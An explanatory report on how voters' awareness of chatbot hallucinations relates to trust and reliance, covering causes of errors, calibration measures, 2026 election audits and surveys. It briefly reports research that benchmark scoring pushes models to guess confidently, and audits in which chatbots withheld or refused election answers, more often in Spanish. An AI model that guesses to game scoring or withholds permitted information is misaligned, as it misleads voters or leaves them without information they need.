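# How knowing that chatbots make errors affects voters' trust in them

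## What awareness, trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Some voters now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini who is standing in an election, what a party proposes, how to register, or when a postal ballot has to arrive. Some of the answers are false, and most users have heard that this happens. The effect of this knowledge is less clear, because a person can know that chatbots make errors and still use them, believe them, or fail to notice a particular error. Researchers study these responses with different methods but often call them all "trust".

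A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Search engines also use LLMs to write the AI summary above the ordinary results, so people may read LLM-written answers without having chosen to use AI. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites an American survey in which 99% of respondents had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised it.

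### Why chatbots state false things

A hallucination is a false statement that an LLM presents as plausible fact. It differs from a lie because nobody intends to deceive. Shao argues that it also differs from ordinary human error because the program holds no belief that could be mistaken. This is a problem for readers because a false sentence can be as fluent and assured as the true one next to it.

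*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns in its training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't work out a date that seldom appeared in its training text. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper proves that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, one should expect at least 20% of the answers about birthdays to be wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

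Post-training, the later stage, could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, so developers who tune their models for high scores end up with models that guess. On this account, hallucination is avoidable in principle. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and declined all other questions would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a chatbot.

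Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, which helps with rare and recent facts. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps. They asked a range of models hard questions on law, research, medicine and programming, followed each with two more questions, and asked for citations. An automated judge then looked up the evidence, in full text where it could. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it, while GPT-5.2-thinking had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%.

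Search mainly reduced faulty references. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's contained details that the cited source did not support. A voter who sees a link to a real election office therefore cannot assume that the linked page supports the chatbot's claim. However, none of the questions concerned elections, and Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated whenever its source failed to support it, even if the claim was true.

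Search can also turn up a bad source. Shao recounts that Google's AI summaries once presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact. The scoring also still rewards guessing when a search finds no definite answer.

Newer models make fewer errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published with an August update of ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI warns that these rates do not reflect everyday use. Still, people who formed their opinion of chatbots a few years ago based it on models that companies have since replaced.

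### Why the stakes are high in elections

Election rules vary by place. Some American states let people register on election day, while others close registration weeks before. The rules also change between elections. In May 2023, voters across England had to show photo identification at local elections for the first time, which made every older guide to polling day wrong on that point. Far less text exists about a county's ballot deadline or a council candidate than about a presidential nominee, and the argument of Kalai and colleagues predicts the most errors on facts that rarely appear in text. Applying their general result to elections is an inference, but the audits of 2026, in which researchers asked chatbots set questions and scored the answers, measured the errors directly.

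Errors about elections can also be harder to recover from than everyday errors. Someone who gets the wrong closing time for a shop can go back tomorrow, but a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote, and the next one may be years away. A voter who gets a false account of a party's tax policy may never learn that it was false.

### Awareness and suspicion, trust and reliance

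General awareness is knowing that chatbots sometimes give false answers, while answer-level suspicion is doubting a particular answer. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat box may create general awareness, but it applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Surveys mostly measure general awareness. For example, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT users whether they knew that hallucinations existed. A person can truthfully answer yes and still believe whatever a chatbot says about their local polling place.

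Trust is a person's expectation that a chatbot's answers are correct. Reliance is believing or acting on an answer, whether or not the person says they trust the chatbot. The distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controls. The review describes a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, reliance also depends on other influences, such as workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort that the alternative would take. A voter may distrust a chatbot but still use its answer late at night, when the election office is closed.

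For elections, it makes sense to also count believing a chatbot's answer as reliance, because voters often act on the answer in a polling booth, where researchers cannot watch. Lee and See do not count belief as reliance.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and reliance, which they call "dependence", and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest one reason. The students thought human experts knew more than AI but found them socially harder to approach, so they trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more. Rising distrust of chatbots in surveys is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped acting on what chatbots tell them.

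### Calibrated trust

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do, rather than by how high it is. They draw this as a graph with the system's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches how well the system performs. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to use a system where it fails. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below the diagonal is too low and leads people to reject useful help, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See call this "distrust", but Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" for LLMs, to stress the opportunities that overcautious users miss.

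Judging whether a voter trusts a chatbot too much or too little requires knowing how accurate the chatbot is on the kind of question the voter asks. For example, a voter who expects 80% of answers to be right overtrusts a chatbot that gets 65% right and undertrusts one that gets 95% right.

Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. A person who trusts a poor chatbot nearly as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust tracks differences between the parts of a system (functional specificity) or changes in the system over time and between situations (temporal specificity). A voter with high functional specificity would trust a chatbot to name the prime minister but hesitate to trust it on a polling station's opening hours. A voter with high temporal specificity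 would revise that judgment after a model update or a change in the law. General awareness alone has very little specificity of either kind, since it concerns chatbots as a whole.

For this reason, a warning that lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike may do little good. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points to earlier research in which lower trust could lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of relying on it more wisely. Trust that is well calibrated on average can also leave voters believing false answers. A voter who correctly expects eight answers in ten to be right, and accepts eight in ten at random, has perfectly calibrated trust but will believe 80% of the false answers.

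### What each method can show

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, groups measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Research on chatbots and voters mostly uses self-report and behavioural measures.

Surveys reach the most people. With a good sample, they can show how many adults in a country know about hallucinations, how many use chatbots for election news and how much they say they trust them. A survey that asks about all three can also show how the answers are related. Longer questionnaires measure trust more carefully. The one in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) asks people to rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express suspicion or fear of harm ("I am wary of the system") and others express confidence ("The system is reliable"). Someone rightly wary of a bad chatbot could give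 the same answers as someone wrongly wary of a good one, so a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment, as *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, points out. A three-item version described in the review did predict people's intention to rely on a system, but that doesn't show whether they would actually rely on it.

Interviews and open-ended questions are better for finding out people's reasons. They showed why students relied on AI that they trusted less, which a rating scale would probably not have done. But participants are usually few or self-selected, and they can't describe hallucinations they didn't notice. An interviewee who reports no bad experiences may have encountered no errors or just not noticed them.

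In an experiment, the researcher knows which answers are right and randomly assigns who sees a warning, so experiments can show cause and effect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies, 20 of which used several steps, typically a first answer, then the AI's advice, then a final answer. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether a person followed the advice or already agreed with it.

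Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments of this type. In the first, 123 students answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed five of them with an LLM, and then answered those five again. The researchers had instructed the LLM to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they came to rely on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The false advice was deliberate and unrelated to voting, so the result concerns reliance in general. It is still discouraging for elections, because voters seldom find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong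 while there is time to learn from it.

Experiments are also limited because participants know they are in a study and lose little if they are wrong. Behaviour logs record what people do when they ask their own questions. They can show whether somebody opened a source, asked a follow-up question or copied the answer into another document, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* used copying, pasting and scrolling to look for signs of overreliance. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, notes that such records capture what users say next and leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If a voter reads a wrong deadline and closes the window, the log does not show whether they believed it or called the election office to check.

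### Telling better judgment from more caution

If people in an experiment accept fewer false answers after a warning, they may have become better at spotting false answers, or they may have started rejecting more answers of every kind. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Merely going along with an AI does not qualify, even if the AI is accurate enough for this to work well. To separate this ability, called discrimination, from general wariness, researchers need to measure both the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that each person accepts.

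Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, turns the two shares into two measures. It pictures each answer as giving the reader an impression of soundness. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reader accepts whatever falls above some personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

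d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means that the person leans toward accepting answers, and c rises as the person becomes warier.

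A user who accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, for example, might react to a warning in at least two ways.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| After it: warier | 80% | 65.5% | 0.44 | −0.62 |
| After it: more discerning | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The warier user accepts fewer wrong answers than before, so a study that counted only those would report a success. But this user has only adopted a stricter criterion, so they also accept fewer right answers, and d′ is unchanged. The more discerning user keeps almost the same criterion and accepts as many right answers as before, but only half as many wrong ones.

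A simpler measure than d′ subtracts the percentage of false answers accepted from the percentage of correct answers accepted. By this measure the warier user has improved, from a gap of 10 points to one of 14.5. The d′ measure shows no improvement because it assumes bell curves of equal width, under which a higher threshold for accepting answers would by itself widen the gap by that much. That assumption may not hold for every task, so it helps when a study publishes both acceptance rates so that readers can calculate either measure. A study that shows people only false answers cannot yield either one.

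The value of wariness without better discrimination depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The warier user accepts right answers 10 percentage points less often and wrong answers 14.5 points less often. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, this user rejects 9.5 more right answers than before and avoids 0.7 errors. If 35 are wrong, the user rejects 6.5 more right answers and avoids 5.1 errors. The more discerning user avoids 1.5 errors in the first case and 10.5 in the second, without rejecting any more right answers in either.

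If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the warier user is better off only if believing a false answer does at least 13 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If 35% are wrong, 1.3 times is enough. A ratio of 13 to 1 is easy to imagine for a registration deadline, provided that the voter who rejects the chatbot's answer looks up the date, which takes a few minutes. A voter who rejects a correct answer and doesn't look up the date can also lose the chance to vote.

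## How often chatbots answered voters' questions wrongly in 2026

Researchers who tested chatbots on election questions in 2026 found error rates from 0% to 36%, so the 5% and 35% in the example above are both realistic. The rate depended largely on which questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

### An early test, in 2024

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They put 26 questions to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral and voted on the 130 answers. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that most raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete. GPT-4 did best, with about one answer in five judged inaccurate.

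All five models gave wrong answers about registering to vote in Nevada. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada has let people register on election day since 2019. An unregistered voter who believed one of these answers after the supposed deadline would have thought it was too late to vote.

The sample was small. The team also tested the models through developer interfaces (APIs) rather than the chatbots that the public uses, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the 51% figure is out of date, but chatbots in 2026 still had trouble with rules that had changed and facts that vary by place.

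### Basic questions about voting

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, reports the lowest error rate. In September and October 2025, the center's researchers tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results by asking how to register to vote in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They checked the 497 answers against official state websites and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's.

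In January and February 2026 they collected 402 more answers from three of the six states, and added questions on polling places, postal voting, candidates and vote counting. They found no factual errors. The two rounds are not directly comparable because the states and questions had changed. Google also began to replace its summaries with lists of links during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 answers consisted of nine words and some links, which left almost nothing that could be false. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its lack of errors is better evidence of progress than Google's.

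Many of these error-free answers were incomplete. ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of queries. Its lists were incomplete in 35.7% of queries about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state, the official who runs elections in many states. Google's summaries left out candidates for governor 44.4% of the time. Most of the omissions involved Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates for governor and more still filing. The percentages for governor are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from small numbers of queries, so they are best read as rough figures.

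ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 55.6%. When the researchers asked for the nearest polling place, the shares rose to 88.2% and 100%. States United says the shares rose because a chatbot cannot know the voter's address and has to refer the voter to the official lookup tool.

### Questions about election news

Forum AI, run by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, reported one of the highest error rates. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome a chance to review the data, according to The Star's *Chatbots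 struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Demos, a British think tank, found a similar rate, 34%, in its test on the Scottish election.

Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. One of its experts wrote in the newsletter post *voters are using ai to fact check* that the tools were getting it wrong "nearly every time". The 90% figure does not support that claim, because it includes answers that were factually correct but that the judges faulted for bias or choice of sources.

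### Detailed questions about voting rules

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, covered voting rules in more detail. In June 2026 the researchers put 15 questions about each of ten American states to six models, in English and in Spanish, with web search available. Seven analysts then compared the models' answers with reference answers drawn mainly from official sources. They marked an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away.

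In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark did so between 61% and 66% of the time. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

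The models erred most often on questions about rules that had changed or that depended on circumstances. On each of four questions, at least 7 of the 12 answers (six models, two languages) were outdated or wrong. For example, every model answered, in at least one language, that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a Pennsylvania postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six models answered that Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature that did not match. The law for 2026 allows five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the answer could miss the deadline.

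Answers in Spanish were worse than those in English. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because the models left out more information, and 18% were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

The models did much better with questions that presupposed fraud or other false claims. They refuted the false claim in 91% of the English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. ISD attributes this to the many fact-checks journalists have published on well-known claims, and warns that the models may fail to refute newer or more local rumours.

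ISD picked states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates do not describe the whole country. It also ran each question once and reached five of the six models through APIs, which may lack safeguards that the public products have.

### Voter guides and voting logistics in October

In October 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of the guides in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Every voter had a race for the House of Representatives on the ballot, but 48% of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in. About 41% named the right district and 11% named a wrong one, which is 22% of the guides that named any district. Wilkins (2026) presented the 48% as an error rate under the headline *ChatGPT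 Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. That is roughly four times the share of guides that named a wrong district.

Some guides contained worse mistakes. ChatGPT added a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed Wyoming's state treasurer, who was running for re-election, as a Senate candidate. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, gave the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district.

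Innovating for the Public Good, an American research group, commissioned a much larger study of seven AI products and 63 close races, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) gives error rates for a sample from October. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was outdated or wrong on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

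| Source | Date of test | Questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | Varied voter questions | Most raters judged the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | Basic voting questions, candidate lists | Any false claim | 0% |
| Bloomberg Law, on Forum AI | Reported May 2026 | Election news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
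| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Detailed voting rules, in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| | | | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026 | Voter guides for an address | Wrong district, where the guide named one | 22% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference in error rates between tests comes from the choice of questions, because chatbots do worse on obscure or recently changed rules than on widely published facts. Even within ISD's test, the share of outdated or wrong answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

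The definition of an error matters about as much. In ISD's data, the error rate for English answers is 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether outdated and incomplete answers count as errors. Under States United's definition, a list that named two of Arizona's nine candidates for governor would count as accurate.

Long answers also give a chatbot more chances to be wrong. Suppose each statement has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five statements then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has about a 33% chance. A voter guide can therefore contain an error far more often than a one-line answer from the same model, even if each sentence is equally reliable. In the 2024 test, Angwin and colleagues found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

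Web search prevents some errors and causes others. As Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*, a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from pages it finds. In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched. But a model that searches can also repeat a website's mistake. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a small website whose owner described himself to the *Post* as "just a guy with a laptop". The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated.

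More established sources can also fail. Wedgewood Polls, a supposed polling firm, admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated survey data. By then its numbers had appeared in several major poll aggregators, including *The New York Times*'s, and in chatbot answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026).

### How companies changed their handling of election questions

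AI companies have tried since 2024 to send voters to better sources, with mixed success. OpenAI pledged in January 2024 to direct people to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers that Angwin and colleagues collected that month mentioned it. In February 2024 Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that sent American users of Claude to TurboVote, a site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. By October 2026 both ChatGPT and Claude placed a link to a partner site below many election answers, and both companies had announced that Democracy Works would supply them with voting information. The *Post* still found serious errors in both chatbots' voter guides. After the newspaper contacted Amazon, the company stopped Alexa from writing such guides.

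Around 2 February 2026, Google began to give only links in response to many election questions, while spot checks on other topics still produced summaries. States United found that the earlier summaries averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the new results averaged 9.6 links and had no explanatory text. Without that text, the share of answers recommending the official state website fell from 55.6% to zero. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, the reasons in its reply were accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because chatbots can also hallucinate about their own makers.

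Withholding answers lowers the error rate, but it leaves voters to find the information elsewhere. In Gardner's figures, chatbots refused, malfunctioned or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Neither solved nor useless

Later tests show that developers have not solved the problem, even though ChatGPT made no factual errors in States United's test. In Gardner's October sample, after OpenAI's August update, ChatGPT gave outdated or wrong answers to one voting question in ten. The two tests used different questions, so ChatGPT did not necessarily get worse.

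The opposite claim, in the title of The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, is also too sweeping. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ISD's English questions, in states that ISD had chosen partly because their rules were changing. All six models that ISD tested usually corrected false claims about fraud.

These audits also checked chatbots' answers against the correct ones but didn't compare using a chatbot with what voters would otherwise have done. Somebody who would have asked a neighbour, or not looked at all, might be better off with a chatbot that is right nine times in ten. Official websites are a better alternative, but de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their sites for outdated pages and PDFs, which can mislead people as well as chatbots.

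The evidence supports using a good chatbot to learn how registration works or when an election takes place, but not relying on any chatbot's unchecked answer for a complete list of candidates, the district of a particular address or a rule that changed recently.

### What a calibrated voter would need to know

The riskiest questions concern rules that have changed since the last election, rules with exceptions, facts that depend on an address, and anything that calls for a full list. To trust chatbots only as much as they deserve, a voter would also need to know that chatbots differ widely in accuracy and that an answer in Spanish is more likely to leave out something important.

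Answers give voters few signs that they are wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had just changed, without saying so. The number and type of links are not much help either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two best models in ISD's test, but GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources, 95% of them from government, while Gemini cited about three times as many, 38% of them from government. A lack of links is a more useful warning, since most answers without links were deficient.

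Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A suspicious reader can look up a wrong deadline, but a list of candidates with two names missing looks complete, and every name on it will pass a check. Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop, in *AI is getting better at election facts*, that a voter who sees only the Republican and the Democrat will think nobody else is running.

ISD found a similar problem in Utah, where postal voters must write four digits of an identification number on their ballot. If they forget, officials can still verify the ballot by its signature. When the researchers asked what happens to a ballot without the number, 10 of 12 answers explained this. But only 9 of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

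## American voters who distrust chatbots and those who use them

Only 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The figure comes from a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, between 12 and 18 October.

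Other polls have found widespread doubt about chatbots' accuracy alongside growing use of them. These findings are paradoxical only if the same people distrust chatbots and use them. The polls measure what people think and do, not the accuracy of the answers they received, and most of the questions are about chatbots in general rather than a particular model.

### Distrust before the 2024 election

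In late July and early August 2024, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the data organisation USAFacts polled 1,019 adults. About two-thirds were not very or not at all confident that AI chatbots and search tools give reliable and factual information, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Only 8% thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts, and 12% thought so of AI-assisted search engines. About four in ten expected AI to make accurate information about the election harder to find, while 16% expected AI to make it easier to find.

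This distrust was reasonable at the time, given how badly the models had done in Angwin and colleagues' test that January. But the poll is a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because the models and the number of people using them have changed greatly.

Jim Duggan, a 68-year-old business owner in Alabama who was interviewed about the poll, used ChatGPT almost every day to draft marketing emails but would never have asked it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said. In a survey with questions about using and trusting chatbots, Duggan would have counted as a distrustful user, but he didn't rely on ChatGPT for tasks he didn't trust it with. His trust depended on the task, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

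### Use and trust in 2026

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots by February 2026. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew worded that question differently.

News reports have misreported one of Pew's figures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who search for information with chatbots. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), show that 42% is the share of all adults who do this, and that the share among chatbot users is 86%.

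Far fewer people use chatbots for news or politics. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how they expected to learn about candidates, and 15% were likely to use a chatbot while 58% were very unlikely to (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). In April, 56% of the 1,000 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

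| Source | Month in 2026 | Who answered | Use of chatbots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | Adults | To search for information | 42% |
| Verasight | April | Adults | To inform themselves about politics, however rarely | Up to 44% |
| Caucus AI | May | Registered voters | Likely to use one to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Haner | August | Adults | To get news, at least sometimes | 15% |
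| Van Green | October | Adults | For information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

The wording of the questions explains much of the spread. Somebody who once asked a chatbot what a tariff is could count as a user in April but not in October. The May poll asked registered voters about their intentions, while the October survey asked all adults what they were doing, so the fall from 15% to 8% does not show that voters changed their minds. Change Research also recruited its respondents through online advertisements and text messages, whereas Pew draws its panel at random. Pew's October survey ended 16 days before the election, so it missed anyone who first turned to a chatbot after that.

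Pew also asked people who use chatbots for election information what they wanted to know, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com reports in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65% looked for information about candidates' lives and careers. Some 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The high error rates that audits found on detailed voting rules therefore directly affected only a small share of adults, though that share is still several million people.

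Trust is harder to follow over time because the 2026 surveys did not repeat the question from 2024. The May poll asked voters which was more accurate about candidates, AI tools or the candidates themselves. AI tools were chosen by 14% and the candidates by 36%, while 14% thought them equally accurate and 36% thought neither was accurate. These answers depend on what people think of politicians as well as AI. In Verasight's survey, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Some of them may have believed a chatbot's facts and still thought the choice was theirs to make.

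### Why national totals cannot settle the matter

Imagine 100 voters, of whom 65 distrust chatbots and 15 ask one about the election. The sceptics might mostly stay away:

| | Asks a chatbot | Does not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts chatbots | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Trusts chatbots | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Or most of the people who ask might be sceptics:

| | Asks a chatbot | Does not ask | Total |
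|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts chatbots | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Trusts chatbots | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

A poll that published only the totals for trust and use would show the same figures for both electorates. In one, 13 of the 15 people who ask a chatbot trust it, so there is almost no paradox. In the other, 12 of the 15 distrust it. If trust and use were unrelated, about 10 of the 15 would distrust it.

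If the share of adults who distrust chatbots and the share who use them add up to more than 100%, the excess is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups. In August 2024, the shares were about 67% and 33%, so it was possible that no user distrusted chatbots, though Duggan shows that some did. If distrust had stayed at 67% while use rose to 49%, at least 16% of adults would have been distrustful users by 2026. But that figure covers chatbot use of every kind, including drafting emails. Only 8% used chatbots for the election, so the totals are compatible with anywhere from none to all of these users distrusting them.

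Verasight's figures imply at least a small overlap between adults who distrust chatbots and those who use them. In the survey, 63% were uncomfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate and 56% never used one for politics, so at least about 7% of adults were uncomfortable but did not answer "never". These answers are consistent, since a voter can use a chatbot to look up a candidate's record and still refuse its advice on how to vote.

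### Breakdowns that help to decide

The best evidence that sceptics avoid chatbots is Pew's February survey, in which the 51% of adults who used no chatbot gave their reasons. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45% of them and a minor reason for another 30%. So about 23% of all adults avoided chatbots largely because they distrusted the information, and another 15% did so partly for that reason.

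However, stated reasons can exaggerate the effect of distrust. More non-users gave lack of interest (60%) or privacy worries (54%) than distrust as a major reason for not using chatbots. Many people who distrust chatbots might not use them even if every answer were right.

The same survey did not measure whether chatbot users trusted the answers, but Pew's August survey came closer. Haner reports that 57% of people who ever got news from chatbots at least sometimes saw information they thought was inaccurate. Since 35% of adults got news this way at least rarely, about 20% of all adults had both used chatbots for news and noticed what they thought were errors, so awareness of errors does not keep everyone away.

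This finding measures awareness of errors rather than trust. A person who sometimes notices an error may still expect most answers to be right, and for many questions that expectation would be accurate. The figures also don't show how often people who notice errors return to chatbots. About 20% of adults got news from chatbots only rarely, and in principle they could be the same people who noticed errors. That is unlikely, because frequent users have more chances to encounter an error, but only a breakdown by frequency of use could rule it out.

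Knowing that chatbots make errors did not make most of these people confident that they could spot them. Only 29% found it easy to tell what was true in news from chatbots, while 36% found it difficult and 34% were not sure, according to the newsletter Plainspoke's *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026). We would expect this if people commonly knew that chatbots make errors but rarely had well-founded suspicions about particular answers. But Pew did not test how well anyone could tell what was true, and those who found it easy may have been overconfident.

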